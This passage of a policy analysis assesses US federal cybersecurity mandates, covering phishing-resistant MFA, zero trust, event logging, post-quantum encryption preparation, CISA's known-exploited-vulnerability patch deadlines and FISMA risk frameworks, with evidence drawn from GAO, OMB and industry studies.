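Progress since then is harder to follow than it was in 2015. The fiscal 2022 report was the first to count phishing-resistant MFA separately from weaker kinds, and said agencies had more work to do on it. By early fiscal 2024, ten of the largest civilian agencies had raised their use of it by at least 20%. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* describes "notable progress" on MFA but gives no percentage. It also says that 12 agencies scored above 90 out of 100 for cybersecurity overall, up from one the year before. But that score combines logins with many other measures, so outsiders can learn much less about logins from it than from the 2016 tables, which gave the share of users for every large agency.

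### Staff who could not carry a card

A mandate can leave people who don't fit it less secure, as happened at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which has more than 130,000 employees. CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story* explains that seasonal workers were not eligible for PIV cards, and that eligible staff could wait months for one. Some laboratory staff had to go through decontamination procedures that would destroy a card. USDA had given workers without cards waivers to log in with a user name and password, so they had the weakest protection, and an attacker needed to phish only one of them.

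USDA began by reviewing its waivers and found that four services covered most of what these employees needed: Windows login, Microsoft's office software, remote network access, and a single sign-on page that opened other applications. It then tested two FIDO methods. One keeps the private key in a chip inside the employee's computer, and the other uses a separate security key. The single sign-on page already handled more than 600 applications, so adding FIDO there protected all of them without changing each one. USDA also linked the logins to its personnel records so that it could issue and cancel them automatically, including for people who had no card.

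About 40,000 USDA users had registered by the time of the report, which CISA announced in November 2024 in *USDA Releases Success Story Detailing the Implementation of Phishing-Resistant Multifactor Authentication*. USDA had started before the 2022 memorandum. The case is good evidence that a large agency can replace its exceptions with secure authentication. It is weaker evidence about the effect on attacks, because CISA wrote the report to encourage others and gave no count of stolen accounts before and after the change.

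### What moved agencies and what held them back

Public scores had little effect by themselves. Agencies had been publishing theirs for three years when the civilian figure stood at 41%. The 2021 deadline did not get most of the large agencies to comply on time either. In 2015, agencies faced both a deadline and public scores, right after a scandal and with senior officials watching. OMB also held 14 CyberStat reviews that fiscal year, up from four the year before. In these reviews, OMB goes through an agency's security with the agency's leaders and agrees with them on what they will fix.

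Officials who ran the later effort also stressed the attention of senior leaders. Chris DeRusha, then the federal chief information security officer, told the 2022 hearing that his office had met repeatedly with deputy secretaries to track progress and hear about obstacles. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that successive leaders at his agency had treated security as essential to its work. Both men were describing their own success, but the speed of the 2015 jump supports their accounts.

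Money seems to have mattered less for the early gains than for the later ones. Scott was still asking Congress for more funding when he announced the sprint's results. Agencies had been issuing cards for years, so many could probably start requiring staff to use them. Fixing old software that cannot work with a card or key costs far more. Under M-22-09, agencies were to pay for the first two years from existing budgets or from other sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, a central pot for replacing outdated systems. GSA had received $29.8 million from that fund in 2021, partly to modernise logins.

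Contractors were another obstacle. DeRusha told the House Homeland Security Committee (2023) that agencies sometimes found a contractor running a system under a contract that did not require MFA. Adding MFA cost more, and the contractor refused to do it. A mandate on the agency could not fix this until someone changed the contract.

### How well the control works

To show that the cards had reduced incidents, OMB estimated that they could have prevented 44% of civilian agencies' security incidents in fiscal 2015. The estimate is probably much too high because it included every incident of phishing, malicious software and improper use, partly on the theory that people behave better when they can be identified. It even counted cases where employees had emailed personal data without encrypting it, which they could do just as easily after logging in with a card.

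OMB also pointed out that these incidents fell from 7,450 in the second quarter to 6,314 in the fourth, while use of the card rose from 72% to 83%. But the first quarter had only 6,390 incidents, and card use was also 72% then. From the first quarter to the fourth, card use rose by 11 percentage points and incidents barely changed.

Studies by technology companies provide better evidence because they can compare accounts with and without MFA. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They reviewed accounts by hand to determine which ones attackers had taken over, then used the results to estimate compromise rates for the wider population. MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22%. If attackers took over 1,000 accounts without MFA, they would take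 over about eight in a similar group that had it. For accounts whose passwords had already leaked, the reduction was 98.56%. Authenticator apps protected accounts better than texted codes.

Microsoft did not assign MFA at random, and organisations that turn it on may also be more careful in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. The study could also have missed intruders whose activity did not look suspicious. Most attacks on business accounts are low-effort attempts made in bulk, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well MFA stops a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular target.

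An older Google study, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), did separate attackers by type. Periwinkle Doerfler and colleagues examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts and the extra checks Google makes when a login seems suspicious. According to Google's summary, a texted code stopped all the automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on a phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. No one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

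The last result is expected from the design of the keys, though people who choose to use only security keys are likely to be unusually cautious. The figures for codes and prompts may now be too favourable, because phishing tools that relay them have become easier to get.

Two attacks in 2022 come closer to a direct comparison. Attackers sent text messages with a link to a fake login page to at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and three of them entered their passwords. The page was built to collect one-time codes as well, but Cloudflare's staff used security keys instead, which stopped the attackers from logging in with the stolen passwords. At around the same time, a very similar attack on the communications company Twilio succeeded, and the intruders reached some of its customers' data. Two companies are a tiny sample, though both faced real attackers.

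The case for requiring phishing-resistant logins is therefore strong for preventing break-ins that use stolen logins, but the effect on all break-ins is smaller. If 30% of an agency's break-ins began with a stolen login, a control that stopped 99% of those would prevent just under 30% of the total. It would prevent fewer if some of the blocked attackers broke in through an unpatched server instead.

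## Mandating an architecture by a deadline: zero trust, event logging and new encryption

M-22-09 required phishing-resistant login as part of a much broader move to zero trust. It told civilian agencies to start rebuilding their systems around zero trust and to reach a set of goals by the end of September 2024. In the older design, an agency guards the edge of its network and largely trusts whoever is inside, so an intruder who gets in can often move from system to system. Zero trust is meant to stop this by checking every request, wherever it comes from.

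Agencies have received two other orders of this kind since 2021. One required them to change how they record activity on their computers, and the other to prepare to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break. GAO has audited all three efforts and found most agencies behind on each. It measured agencies against a fixed target for completion only in its logging audit.

### Five pillars, some firmer than others

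OMB grouped the zero trust goals under five "pillars" from a model CISA developed. Each pillar included some requirements that an auditor could check and others that only set a direction.

| Pillar | Fairly concrete demand | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Staff use phishing-resistant logins for each application | Merge separate login systems into as few as practicable |
| Devices | Keep a complete inventory of the agency's devices | Be able to prevent, detect and respond to incidents on them |
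| Networks | Encrypt all internal web traffic and address lookups | Begin carrying out a plan to split the network into isolated parts |
| Applications | Accept reports of flaws from outsiders | Treat every application as if it were on the internet |
| Data | Set up logging across the whole agency | Be "on a clear, shared path" to protections based on the type of data |

An auditor can show that an inventory is incomplete by finding one missing device. Showing that an agency is not on a path to zero trust is much harder, because taking the first step is enough to be on it. OMB itself called the strategy a starting point and aimed for "early zero trust maturity" by the deadline, so an agency could meet every goal on time and still be years from a finished design.

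M-22-09 was a hybrid rule that combined named safeguards with management-based requirements. It gave each agency 30 days to name an official to lead the work and 60 days to send OMB and CISA a plan. The Defense Department has a separate deadline of 2027. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of the 24 Defense business programs it reviewed had not yet developed zero trust plans.

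### What GAO found about zero trust

In November 2026 GAO reported on the plans of 22 large civilian agencies as they stood in August, almost two years after the deadline. Almost all had a plan, but only five had addressed all the OMB and NIST guidance that GAO selected for the review.

FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) named the five as the Social Security Administration, GSA, and the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. The headline overstates the finding, because GAO judged only plans and documentation. It did not test whether the agencies' systems would stop an intruder, or establish that the agencies had finished building anything.

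GAO's 40 recommendations to the other 17 agencies show the kind of gap it was looking for. It told the Education Department to update its plan to fully identify the "actors" in its systems, meaning whoever or whatever uses them. It told the Commerce Department, among other things, to document who was responsible for the work. The Department of Health and Human Services received six, partly because it had no central plan. Its officials said they were tracking progress across their many component agencies instead.

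An agency needed a complete plan, but not strong defences, to be among the five rather than the 17. The Department of Agriculture had given tens of thousands of staff phishing-resistant logins, but GAO faulted it for not fully documenting the state of its key systems or identifying all its actors.

OMB had also asked agencies to document the zero trust maturity of all their high-value and high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most damage. According to FedScoop, 13 agencies had done this fully, six partially and three not at all. An agency could comply by truthfully reporting that all of those systems were at the lowest maturity level. The missing documentation still matters, because leaders who don't know the state of their most important systems can't easily decide where to spend money. An agency that can't describe those systems two years after the deadline has probably not finished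 rebuilding them.

Officials gave GAO many reasons for the gaps, including shortages of staff and money. Thirteen agencies agreed with the recommendations and four took no position. In an undated survey reported by Security Magazine, 58% of respondents named the need to rebuild or replace old infrastructure as a main challenge, and half had trouble working out which technologies they needed. Sixty-three percent expected their agencies to meet the zero trust requirements on time or early.

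### The logging mandate and its tiers

A log is a computer's record of events such as logins, file transfers and changes to a user's privileges. Investigators use logs to work out how an intruder got in and what they took. After the SolarWinds attack, Shalanda Young, then OMB's acting director, issued M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), which set out what agencies had to record.

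The memorandum was far more prescriptive than the zero trust strategy. It listed the data each log entry had to contain and specified timestamps to the thousandth of a second, set by a GPS clock where possible. It ranked logs by how critical they were and placed agencies in four tiers. In August 2023, when the final deadline fell, GAO counted the agencies in each tier.

| Tier | What the agency has done | Deadline | Agencies |
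|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Not met all the requirements for the most critical logs | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | Met the requirements for the most critical logs | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Also met those for logs of intermediate criticality | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | Met the requirements for all logs | August 2023 | 3 |

Twenty of the 23 agencies had missed the final deadline, and 17 of them had missed even the first one, a year earlier. Ten of the 20 could not say when they would reach tier 3.

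The scoring made the result look somewhat worse than it was. An agency reached a tier only when all its components had met every requirement, so one weak bureau could hold back a whole department. If a department has ten bureaus, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the whole department has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). An agency that had nearly finished could also get the same score as one that had barely started. One official said his agency was still at tier 0 after completing 98% of the work for tier 1. The State Department was at tier 0 too, even though it had used its logs to discover a theft of government email that June.

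But the requirements were very expensive to meet. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and estimated it would need to collect 70 to comply. Another thought the work would take more than nine years without extra money for contractors. Seventeen agencies said they needed more storage, and 12 had gaps in their technology or complications with existing systems, such as old equipment.

The three agencies at tier 3 were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work begun before the memorandum. Agriculture, for example, was already consolidating its security operations centres under an order from fiscal 2018. For these two agencies, the work took longer than the two-year deadline suggests.

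### A single tool at the same agencies

The executive order behind the logging rules also required agencies to install endpoint detection and response, software that watches laptops, servers and other devices for signs of an attack. OMB wanted it on at least 80% of government-issued equipment by the end of September 2023. A month before that deadline, all 23 agencies had chosen a product and begun installing it, and 16 reported reaching 80%.

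The comparison is useful because the agencies, the period and the original order were the same. 70% of agencies met the software target early, but only 13% met the logging target on time. Part of the difference comes from the targets, since an agency could leave a fifth of its devices without the software and still pass. CISA also put $257 million into helping agencies with this software and a related monitoring programme. The software was also simpler to adopt, because an agency could buy one product and install it device by device, whereas logging required changes to many kinds of systems and continued spending on storage.

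### How maturity scores can mislead

M-21-31's tiers form a maturity model, a scale that sorts organisations into stages by the practices they have adopted. Agencies can use such a model to plan a redesign in steps, and OMB can use it to compare agencies. The meaning of a high score depends on what the scale measures.

Inspectors general use a different scale, from "ad hoc" at level 1 to "optimized" at level 5, to rate how well an agency manages its security processes. In fiscal 2022 they put 15 of the 23 agencies at level 4 or 5 for the function that includes responding to incidents, and level 4 counts as effective. The Justice Department received a 5, but in August 2023 it was at tier 0 for logging. The scores could both be correct, because a department can have well-run procedures for handling an attack and still lack some of the required records. However, readers could not have seen that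 gap from the first score alone.

### A second attempt at logging

Russell Vought, OMB's director, rescinded M-21-31 in May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), he credited M-21-31 with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but said that some requirements, such as keeping vast amounts of data with no clear use, had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) still cited GAO's count from 2023, so it is hard to tell how much more progress agencies had made by 2026.

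The replacement is a hybrid rule that describes itself as risk-based but sets quite specific minimums. CISA had 90 days to publish a reference design, and each agency then has 90 days to write a logging plan that suits its own risks. Agencies must reach level 3 of a new maturity model within 320 days of CISA's publication. If CISA published on time, that deadline falls in July 2027, almost four years after the original one.

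The new model scores each information system separately, and agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% finished can now show its progress. A system's overall level is still its lowest score on any of five elements, including its device inventory, the share of devices it collects logs from, and how long it keeps those logs.

At level 3, the inventory must list at least 90% of a system's devices and other assets, and the agency must have the required logs for at least 90% of the assets in the inventory. An agency could therefore meet both thresholds with the required logs for as little as 81% of the system's assets (0.9 × 0.9). At level 1 the figure is 35% (0.7 × 0.5). These gaps matter because an intruder may well choose a device that is missing from the inventory.

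The memorandum is also inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs immediately searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but level 3 requires only three. Level 4 requires six months but has no deadline, so an agency could reach the required level on time without meeting the baseline.

An analyst who spoke to CyberScoop questioned whether OMB should have withdrawn the old rules before the new ones were in place, although another observer praised the change. The analyst's concern is reasonable because the old memorandum lost its force immediately, while the first new logging targets come 120 days after CISA publishes its design.

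### Preparing for quantum computers

Much of the encryption that agencies use relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) says today's quantum computers can't do this, but that most industry experts expect one that can, possibly as soon as the 2030s.

Agencies have to act well before then because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a personnel file must stay secret for 15 years and a machine that can break its encryption arrives in 12, an attacker who copies the file today will be able to read it three years too soon, even if the agency replaces the encryption next year.

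OMB told agencies in 2022 to start preparing. GAO assessed 24 of them on three practices based on that guidance. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) lists the practices as keeping an inventory of systems with vulnerable encryption, identifying the money needed to replace it, and testing the new methods. Only one agency had fully addressed any of the practices, and none had fully addressed all three.

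Most inventories left out some of the agency's high-value or high-impact systems. Agencies lacked cryptography experts and automated tools for finding the encryption they used, which is often built into other products. One department had more than 4 million physical or virtual devices on its unclassified systems alone. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, and one disagreed with three of its four recommendations.

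Of GAO's three results, "none of 24" is the weakest evidence of how secure agencies are today, though it sounds the worst, because GAO was checking early preparation for a threat that had not yet arrived. The report is also the public version of a sensitive one from September 2025, and the audit ended before OMB issued firmer instructions in June 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that agencies must now submit a plan and replace their encryption in phases. The plans were due by the end of October, with the most critical systems to go first. NIST published a roadmap for the change that same month, according to Dille (2026) in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*.

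### Why a redesign is harder to mandate

All three redesigns begin with an inventory, because an agency can't isolate, log or re-encrypt a system it doesn't know it has. GAO found incomplete inventories in its audits of both zero trust and encryption. A login mandate depends less on a complete inventory when one sign-on page covers hundreds of applications, as it did at the Department of Agriculture.

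The timing of funding is a problem, as well as the amount. Agencies plan their budgets well in advance, and officials told GAO that two years was too short to secure funding for logging. M-22-09 asked agencies for a budget estimate only for fiscal 2024, and the deadline was the end of that year. Before fiscal 2024, agencies had to use existing budgets or seek money from sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund.

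Setting a clear end point did not solve these problems, since most agencies missed the one in M-21-31 by a wide margin. It did let GAO count exactly how many had failed, which gave OMB good reason to reconsider its requirements. The zero trust strategy set no such end point for the design as a whole, so GAO could examine agencies' plans, but its audit does not show how many agencies succeeded. When a rule leaves the end point vague, auditors tend to fall back on reviewing documents, which gives agencies a reason to improve the documents first.

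OMB could reduce the problem by breaking a redesign into single controls and setting a percentage target for each, as it did with the detection software. That would make progress easier to check, though an agency could hit every target and still leave gaps between the controls. Some changes are hard to divide. Two computers can't use a new encryption method with each other until both support it, so an agency may have to wait for its suppliers and for other agencies.

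Purchases made long before a deadline can also determine whether an agency can meet it. In December 2026 the National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems, which come under separate rules. It warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

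## Patch deadlines for known exploited flaws

Installing a patch is a much smaller job than redesigning a network, but agencies have far too many patches to install all of them at once. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports more than 25,000 new software flaws in 2022 alone. Attackers never use most of them, so a rule that made agencies fix every flaw quickly would waste much of their effort. But agencies that could choose which flaws to fix might leave the dangerous ones open. In November 2021 CISA tried to avoid both problems by giving agencies a short list of flaws and a due date for each.

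### A list that changes without a new rule

CISA did this through a binding operational directive, *BOD 22-01*, which covered all civilian agencies' information systems, including those that contractors hosted for them. The directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a public reference number and a clear remedy, usually a patch, and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it.

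CISA says it lists a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence that it has been exploited. Agencies then had two weeks to fix it, or six months if the flaw's reference number dated from before 2021. CISA could change these periods when the risk was grave. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that CISA had switched to three weeks for most new entries by spring 2022. An agency that couldn't install a patch in time had to take the equipment off its network or isolate it. CISA granted no waivers, though it offered to discuss hard cases.

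CISA checked progress by collecting data from agencies' own monitoring tools through a federal dashboard and by scanning their systems from the internet. These scans can't detect flaws visible only from inside a network, so for those CISA depended on the agencies' data. SecurityWeek noted that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline. But CISA had to report every year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director on agencies' progress and outstanding problems.

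Like the pipeline patching rule, BOD 22-01 was a prescriptive mandate. CISA kept the directive current by putting the details in the catalogue, so it could add about 17 flaws a month in 2023 without issuing a new directive. CISA's discretion was also limited, because it could list a flaw only if it had evidence that the flaw had been exploited, not just because the flaw looked dangerous.

### What CISA measured

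Agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in roughly the first two years, including 7 million in 2023, according to SecurityWeek. That total is hard to interpret because one flaw on a thousand laptops presumably counts as a thousand instances, and because it doesn't show how many instances remained unfixed.

CISA's figures on exposure are more useful. The Record reported that, according to Eric Goldstein, the share of listed flaws that agencies left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. He also said that agencies' "attack surface" from listed flaws reachable over the internet shrank by 79% between fiscal 2022 and 2023, even though the list grew. On average, listed flaws were fixed nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster if they were reachable from the internet.

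Some of this improvement was probably a one-time gain from clearing a backlog, because CISA included many older flaws when it launched the catalogue.

Comparing agencies with organisations outside the directive helps to separate its effect from the general trend. Among local governments and critical infrastructure operators, exposures of 45 days or more fell by only 31%. If agencies would also have improved by 31% without the directive, their long exposures would have fallen to 69% of the original level. They actually fell to 28%, so on that assumption the directive removed 59% of the long exposures that would otherwise have remained (1 − 0.28/0.69).

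The assumption is shaky because federal agencies may have more money and staff for security than a county government, and they were working under other security orders at the same time. Local governments could read the same public catalogue, so it may also have caused some of their improvement, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

### Bitsight's comparison

Edwards works for Bitsight, which sells cyber risk services, and he used its internet scans of 1.4 million organisations during 2023. The scans could detect 195 of the listed flaws, about a fifth of the catalogue, and only on internet-facing equipment. For each organisation, he recorded when Bitsight first and last detected a flaw. He then estimated repair times with survival analysis, a method that can include flaws that were still open when the study ended.

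Organisations took about 175 days to fix half of their listed flaws, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Listed flaws were more severe on average, which explains part of the difference. Comparing flaws of similar severity, Edwards found that organisations fixed critical ones 2.6 times as fast if they were listed, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity ones.

Edwards also found that federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed only 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for everyone else.

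The study can't isolate the directive's effect. It covers a single year, so it doesn't show whether agencies were faster before November 2021. A 2019 CISA directive had already required them to fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems. Edwards also found that larger organisations fixed listed flaws faster, and he compared federal agencies, many of which are large, with organisations of every size.

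The measured on-time rates may be lower than the true rates for everyone. Bitsight could not detect one flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software until September 2023, when the only organisations that still had it were already late.

A better test would track repair times at the same agencies from before 2021 and compare them with those at organisations of similar size. Still, CISA and Bitsight used different data and both found that agencies did better than organisations the directive did not cover. The directive probably sped up repairs, but by an uncertain amount, and neither set of figures measures break-ins.

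### Are these the right flaws to fix?

Healey objected to fixed patch deadlines because the person setting them doesn't know what other defences an organisation has. CISA replies that it lists flaws because attackers have used them, which they have done with less than 4% of known flaws. Severity scores, the usual alternative, don't account for real attacks. Attackers also combine several lower-scored flaws, using one to get in and others to gain more control.

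This is a good argument for the list but a weaker one for the deadlines. A flaw that attackers have used against a hospital's public website may pose little danger on an agency server that outsiders can't reach, but BOD 22-01 normally set the same deadline for that server as for an agency's public website.

Another objection is that urgent patches take staff away from worse problems. CISA says the directive did not release agencies from their other duties, but this doesn't give them more staff. The better answer is that the list is short, though many organisations still struggle with it. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from Verizon's 2026 breach report showing that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in the previous year and that the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days. Most of these organisations were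 presumably outside the directive, so the figures suggest that publishing a list is not enough to get flaws fixed quickly.

The objection about timing is harder to answer, because CISA can't list a flaw until attackers have used it. CISA's figures, published with BOD 22-01, show that attackers were using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days. For most listed flaws, a two-week deadline therefore fell after attacks had started.

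VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* cites a more recent Google estimate that the mean time to exploit a flaw is now minus seven days, meaning that attacks start on average a week before the patch comes out. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even if most attacks start after the patch. For example, if attackers started using nine flaws two days after their patches and a tenth flaw 90 days before its patch, the mean would be about minus seven days.

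A late patch still protects organisations that attackers haven't reached. According to CISA, attackers took more than 28 days to start using one in four exploited flaws. But a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in, and BOD 22-01 did not generally require agencies to look for one.

### Three days to patch

In June 2026, CISA replaced BOD 22-01 and the 2019 directive with *BOD 26-04* (2026), according to Smith (2026) in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The new directive cites attackers' use of AI as a reason to act faster. An attacker can find a flaw by comparing patched software with the old version, and AI can speed up that work. Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, called the directive "an initial step" against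 the abilities of new AI models.

The evidence that attacks are getting faster is strong, but the size of the change is uncertain. Heaton cites an estimate by the security company Checkmarx that the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days now. That is hard to reconcile with CISA's 2021 median, which was already about two days. The two figures probably cover different sets of flaws. Heaton also reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack chain that no earlier model had completed, succeeding in three out of ten benchmark cases.

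BOD 26-04 sets deadlines based on whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether outsiders can reach the equipment over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack would give them total or only partial control of the software. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for all 16 combinations, which the table below rearranges.

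| Equipment and attack | Unlisted, partial control | Unlisted, total control | Listed, partial control | Listed, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, can't automate | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, can automate | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus check for intruders |
| Exposed, can't automate | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus check for intruders |
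| Exposed, can automate | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus check for intruders |

CISA has addressed much of the earlier criticism. It now considers whether outsiders can reach the equipment, and an unlisted flaw can get a three-day deadline before anyone has reported an attack. In the most serious cases, agencies must also look for signs that an intruder got in before the patch.

Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, summarises CISA's recommended timetable for that check. Within two hours of a new listing, an agency should decide whether it needs to investigate. Before installing the patch, it should save evidence from the computer's memory, which is lost when the machine shuts down. A report on what happened is due within 72 hours.

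The directive is still a prescriptive mandate, although *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the new approach as patching by risk. CISA sets the deadlines, unlike in most "risk-based" federal policy, and no listed flaw has a deadline longer than 14 days. An agency can get more time by taking a system off the internet, but not by arguing that the risk is acceptable.

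CISA expects the total workload to be manageable. Butera said that only 1% of agencies' flaws needed a three-day fix and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. He was confident that agencies could meet the three-day deadline despite deep cuts to their budgets and staff. It's too early to tell whether he is right, because agencies have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same day.

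CISA has already set very short deadlines. On October 27, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers were already using the flaws. DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

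### Why CISA can check these deadlines

The mandate is unusually easy to check because CISA can see many of the results itself. An outside scan can show that a public server still has a listed flaw after the due date, whatever the agency's documents say. Auditors reviewing zero trust plans had no such test. The short list also makes it harder for an agency to claim it didn't know which flaws mattered. CISA has taken this selective approach further by ending its weekly bulletin of new flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

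The new deadlines depend on more information than the old ones. CISA says it publishes answers to three of the four questions for every flaw with a reference number, leaving agencies to determine whether their equipment is exposed. But VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, found that only 45.8% of these flaws had the necessary ratings. Agencies would have to assess the rest themselves, and two agencies could arrive at different deadlines for the same flaw.

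If an agency can't show that a device is unreachable from public networks, CISA treats it as exposed and applies the fastest deadline, according to the patching company Automox. This gives agencies a reason to keep good inventories. They must also let CISA keep scanning their systems, and every quarter they must attest to which internet addresses and domain names are exposed. If an agency leaves a server off that list, CISA may never scan it.

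## Risk-based frameworks and agency discretion: the record of FISMA

FISMA requires each agency to run a security programme that suits its own risks. NIST's Risk Management Framework, the main management-based rule in federal cybersecurity, sets out the steps for each computer system, ending with a senior official formally accepting the risk that remains. An agency can justify going without many safeguards by arguing that the risk is acceptable, but it can't use that argument to excuse missing one of CISA's patching deadlines.

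### One system, from rating to signature

Suppose an agency runs a website where small businesses apply for grants, and the site stores their tax numbers and bank details. Officials first rate the harm that would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or took the site offline. They might rate theft and alteration as moderate, and an outage as low because applicants could use paper forms for a few weeks. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system, so the site is rated moderate.

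The agency then chooses controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 safeguards and optional enhancements, from door locks to encryption. NIST's starting set, or baseline, has about 150 entries for a low rating, 290 for moderate and 370 for high.

Next, the agency *tailors* the baseline. The moderate set includes a backup site that can take over after a disaster, but the agency may drop it because it rated the harm from an outage as low. It can also replace one control with another that gives comparable protection. Many controls contain blanks. One requires agencies to install security updates within a period that each agency defines, so agencies that write "15 days" and "90 days" have both adopted it. NIST also prepares ready-made adjustments, called overlays, for particular kinds of systems, including AI.

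Once staff have put the controls in place, an assessor reads documents, interviews staff and tests equipment. If the assessor finds that four administrators log in with only a password and that the bank details are unencrypted, the agency doesn't have to fix either problem before it opens the site. It can list them in a "plan of action and milestones", which gives a due date for each weakness.

A senior official then reads the assessment and the list, and decides whether to sign an authorisation to operate. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) defines the authorisation as a decision to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The agency then monitors the system, and the official can withdraw the authorisation if the risk grows.

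The grants site could therefore open with both weaknesses even if the agency followed every step. A more cautious official could read the same assessment and refuse to sign. The framework alone allows either decision, though separate federal mandates now cover logins and encryption.

In fiscal 2022, the 23 largest civilian agencies had 6,218 systems, and officials had authorised 5,959 of them. The other 259 were running without authorisation, and one agency had authorised only 54% of its systems. Red teams, which imitate real attackers, had tested 318 systems, or 5%. Officials therefore accepted the risk for most systems without seeing how the defences held up against a red team.

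### What "effective" means to an inspector general

The 2002 version of FISMA required inspectors general to assess whether their agencies complied with the rules. The 2014 version also requires them to assess whether the security programme is effective. They do this using the five-level maturity scale, which the table below illustrates with patching.

| Level | What the agency does | How it might handle patches |
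|---|---|---|
| 1, ad hoc | Reacts to problems without a formal process | Staff install a patch when someone notices a flaw |
| 2, defined | Has written policies but follows them unevenly | The policy sets a 30-day limit, which some offices ignore |
| 3, consistently implemented | Follows its policies but doesn't measure how well they work | Every office follows the policy, but nobody tracks repair times |
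| 4, managed and measurable | Measures its results and acts on them | Managers track repair times and step in where they are slow |
| 5, optimized | Regularly updates its practices as threats and needs change | The agency shortens its limits when attacks speed up |

OMB treats level 4 as effective, meaning that the programme is well managed. Inspectors must test a sample of the agency's systems, so the rating depends on more than paperwork, but the scale sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

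Inspectors score individual measures, then combine the scores into ratings for five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Until 2022, guidance told them to use the most common score in each group. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), published by the inspectors general's own council, CIGIE, gives an example with four scores of 4 and three of 2. The most common score is 4, which counts as effective. Inspectors have used averages since 2023, and the average of these scores is only 3.1.

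### Sixty per cent or one third

CIGIE found that the share of agencies with effective programmes stayed at about 60% from fiscal 2020 to 2023. GAO found a much lower share among the largest agencies. Eight of 23 had effective programmes in fiscal 2022, and no more than eight did in any year from 2017. Both counts use the inspectors' ratings. The table combines OMB's counts of effective programmes with CIGIE's counts of participating agencies.

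| Fiscal year | Large agencies | Small and independent agencies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 45 of 62 (73%) | 52 of 86 (60%) |
| 2021 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 50 of 62 (81%) | 55 of 86 (64%) |
| 2022 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 51 of 84 (61%) |
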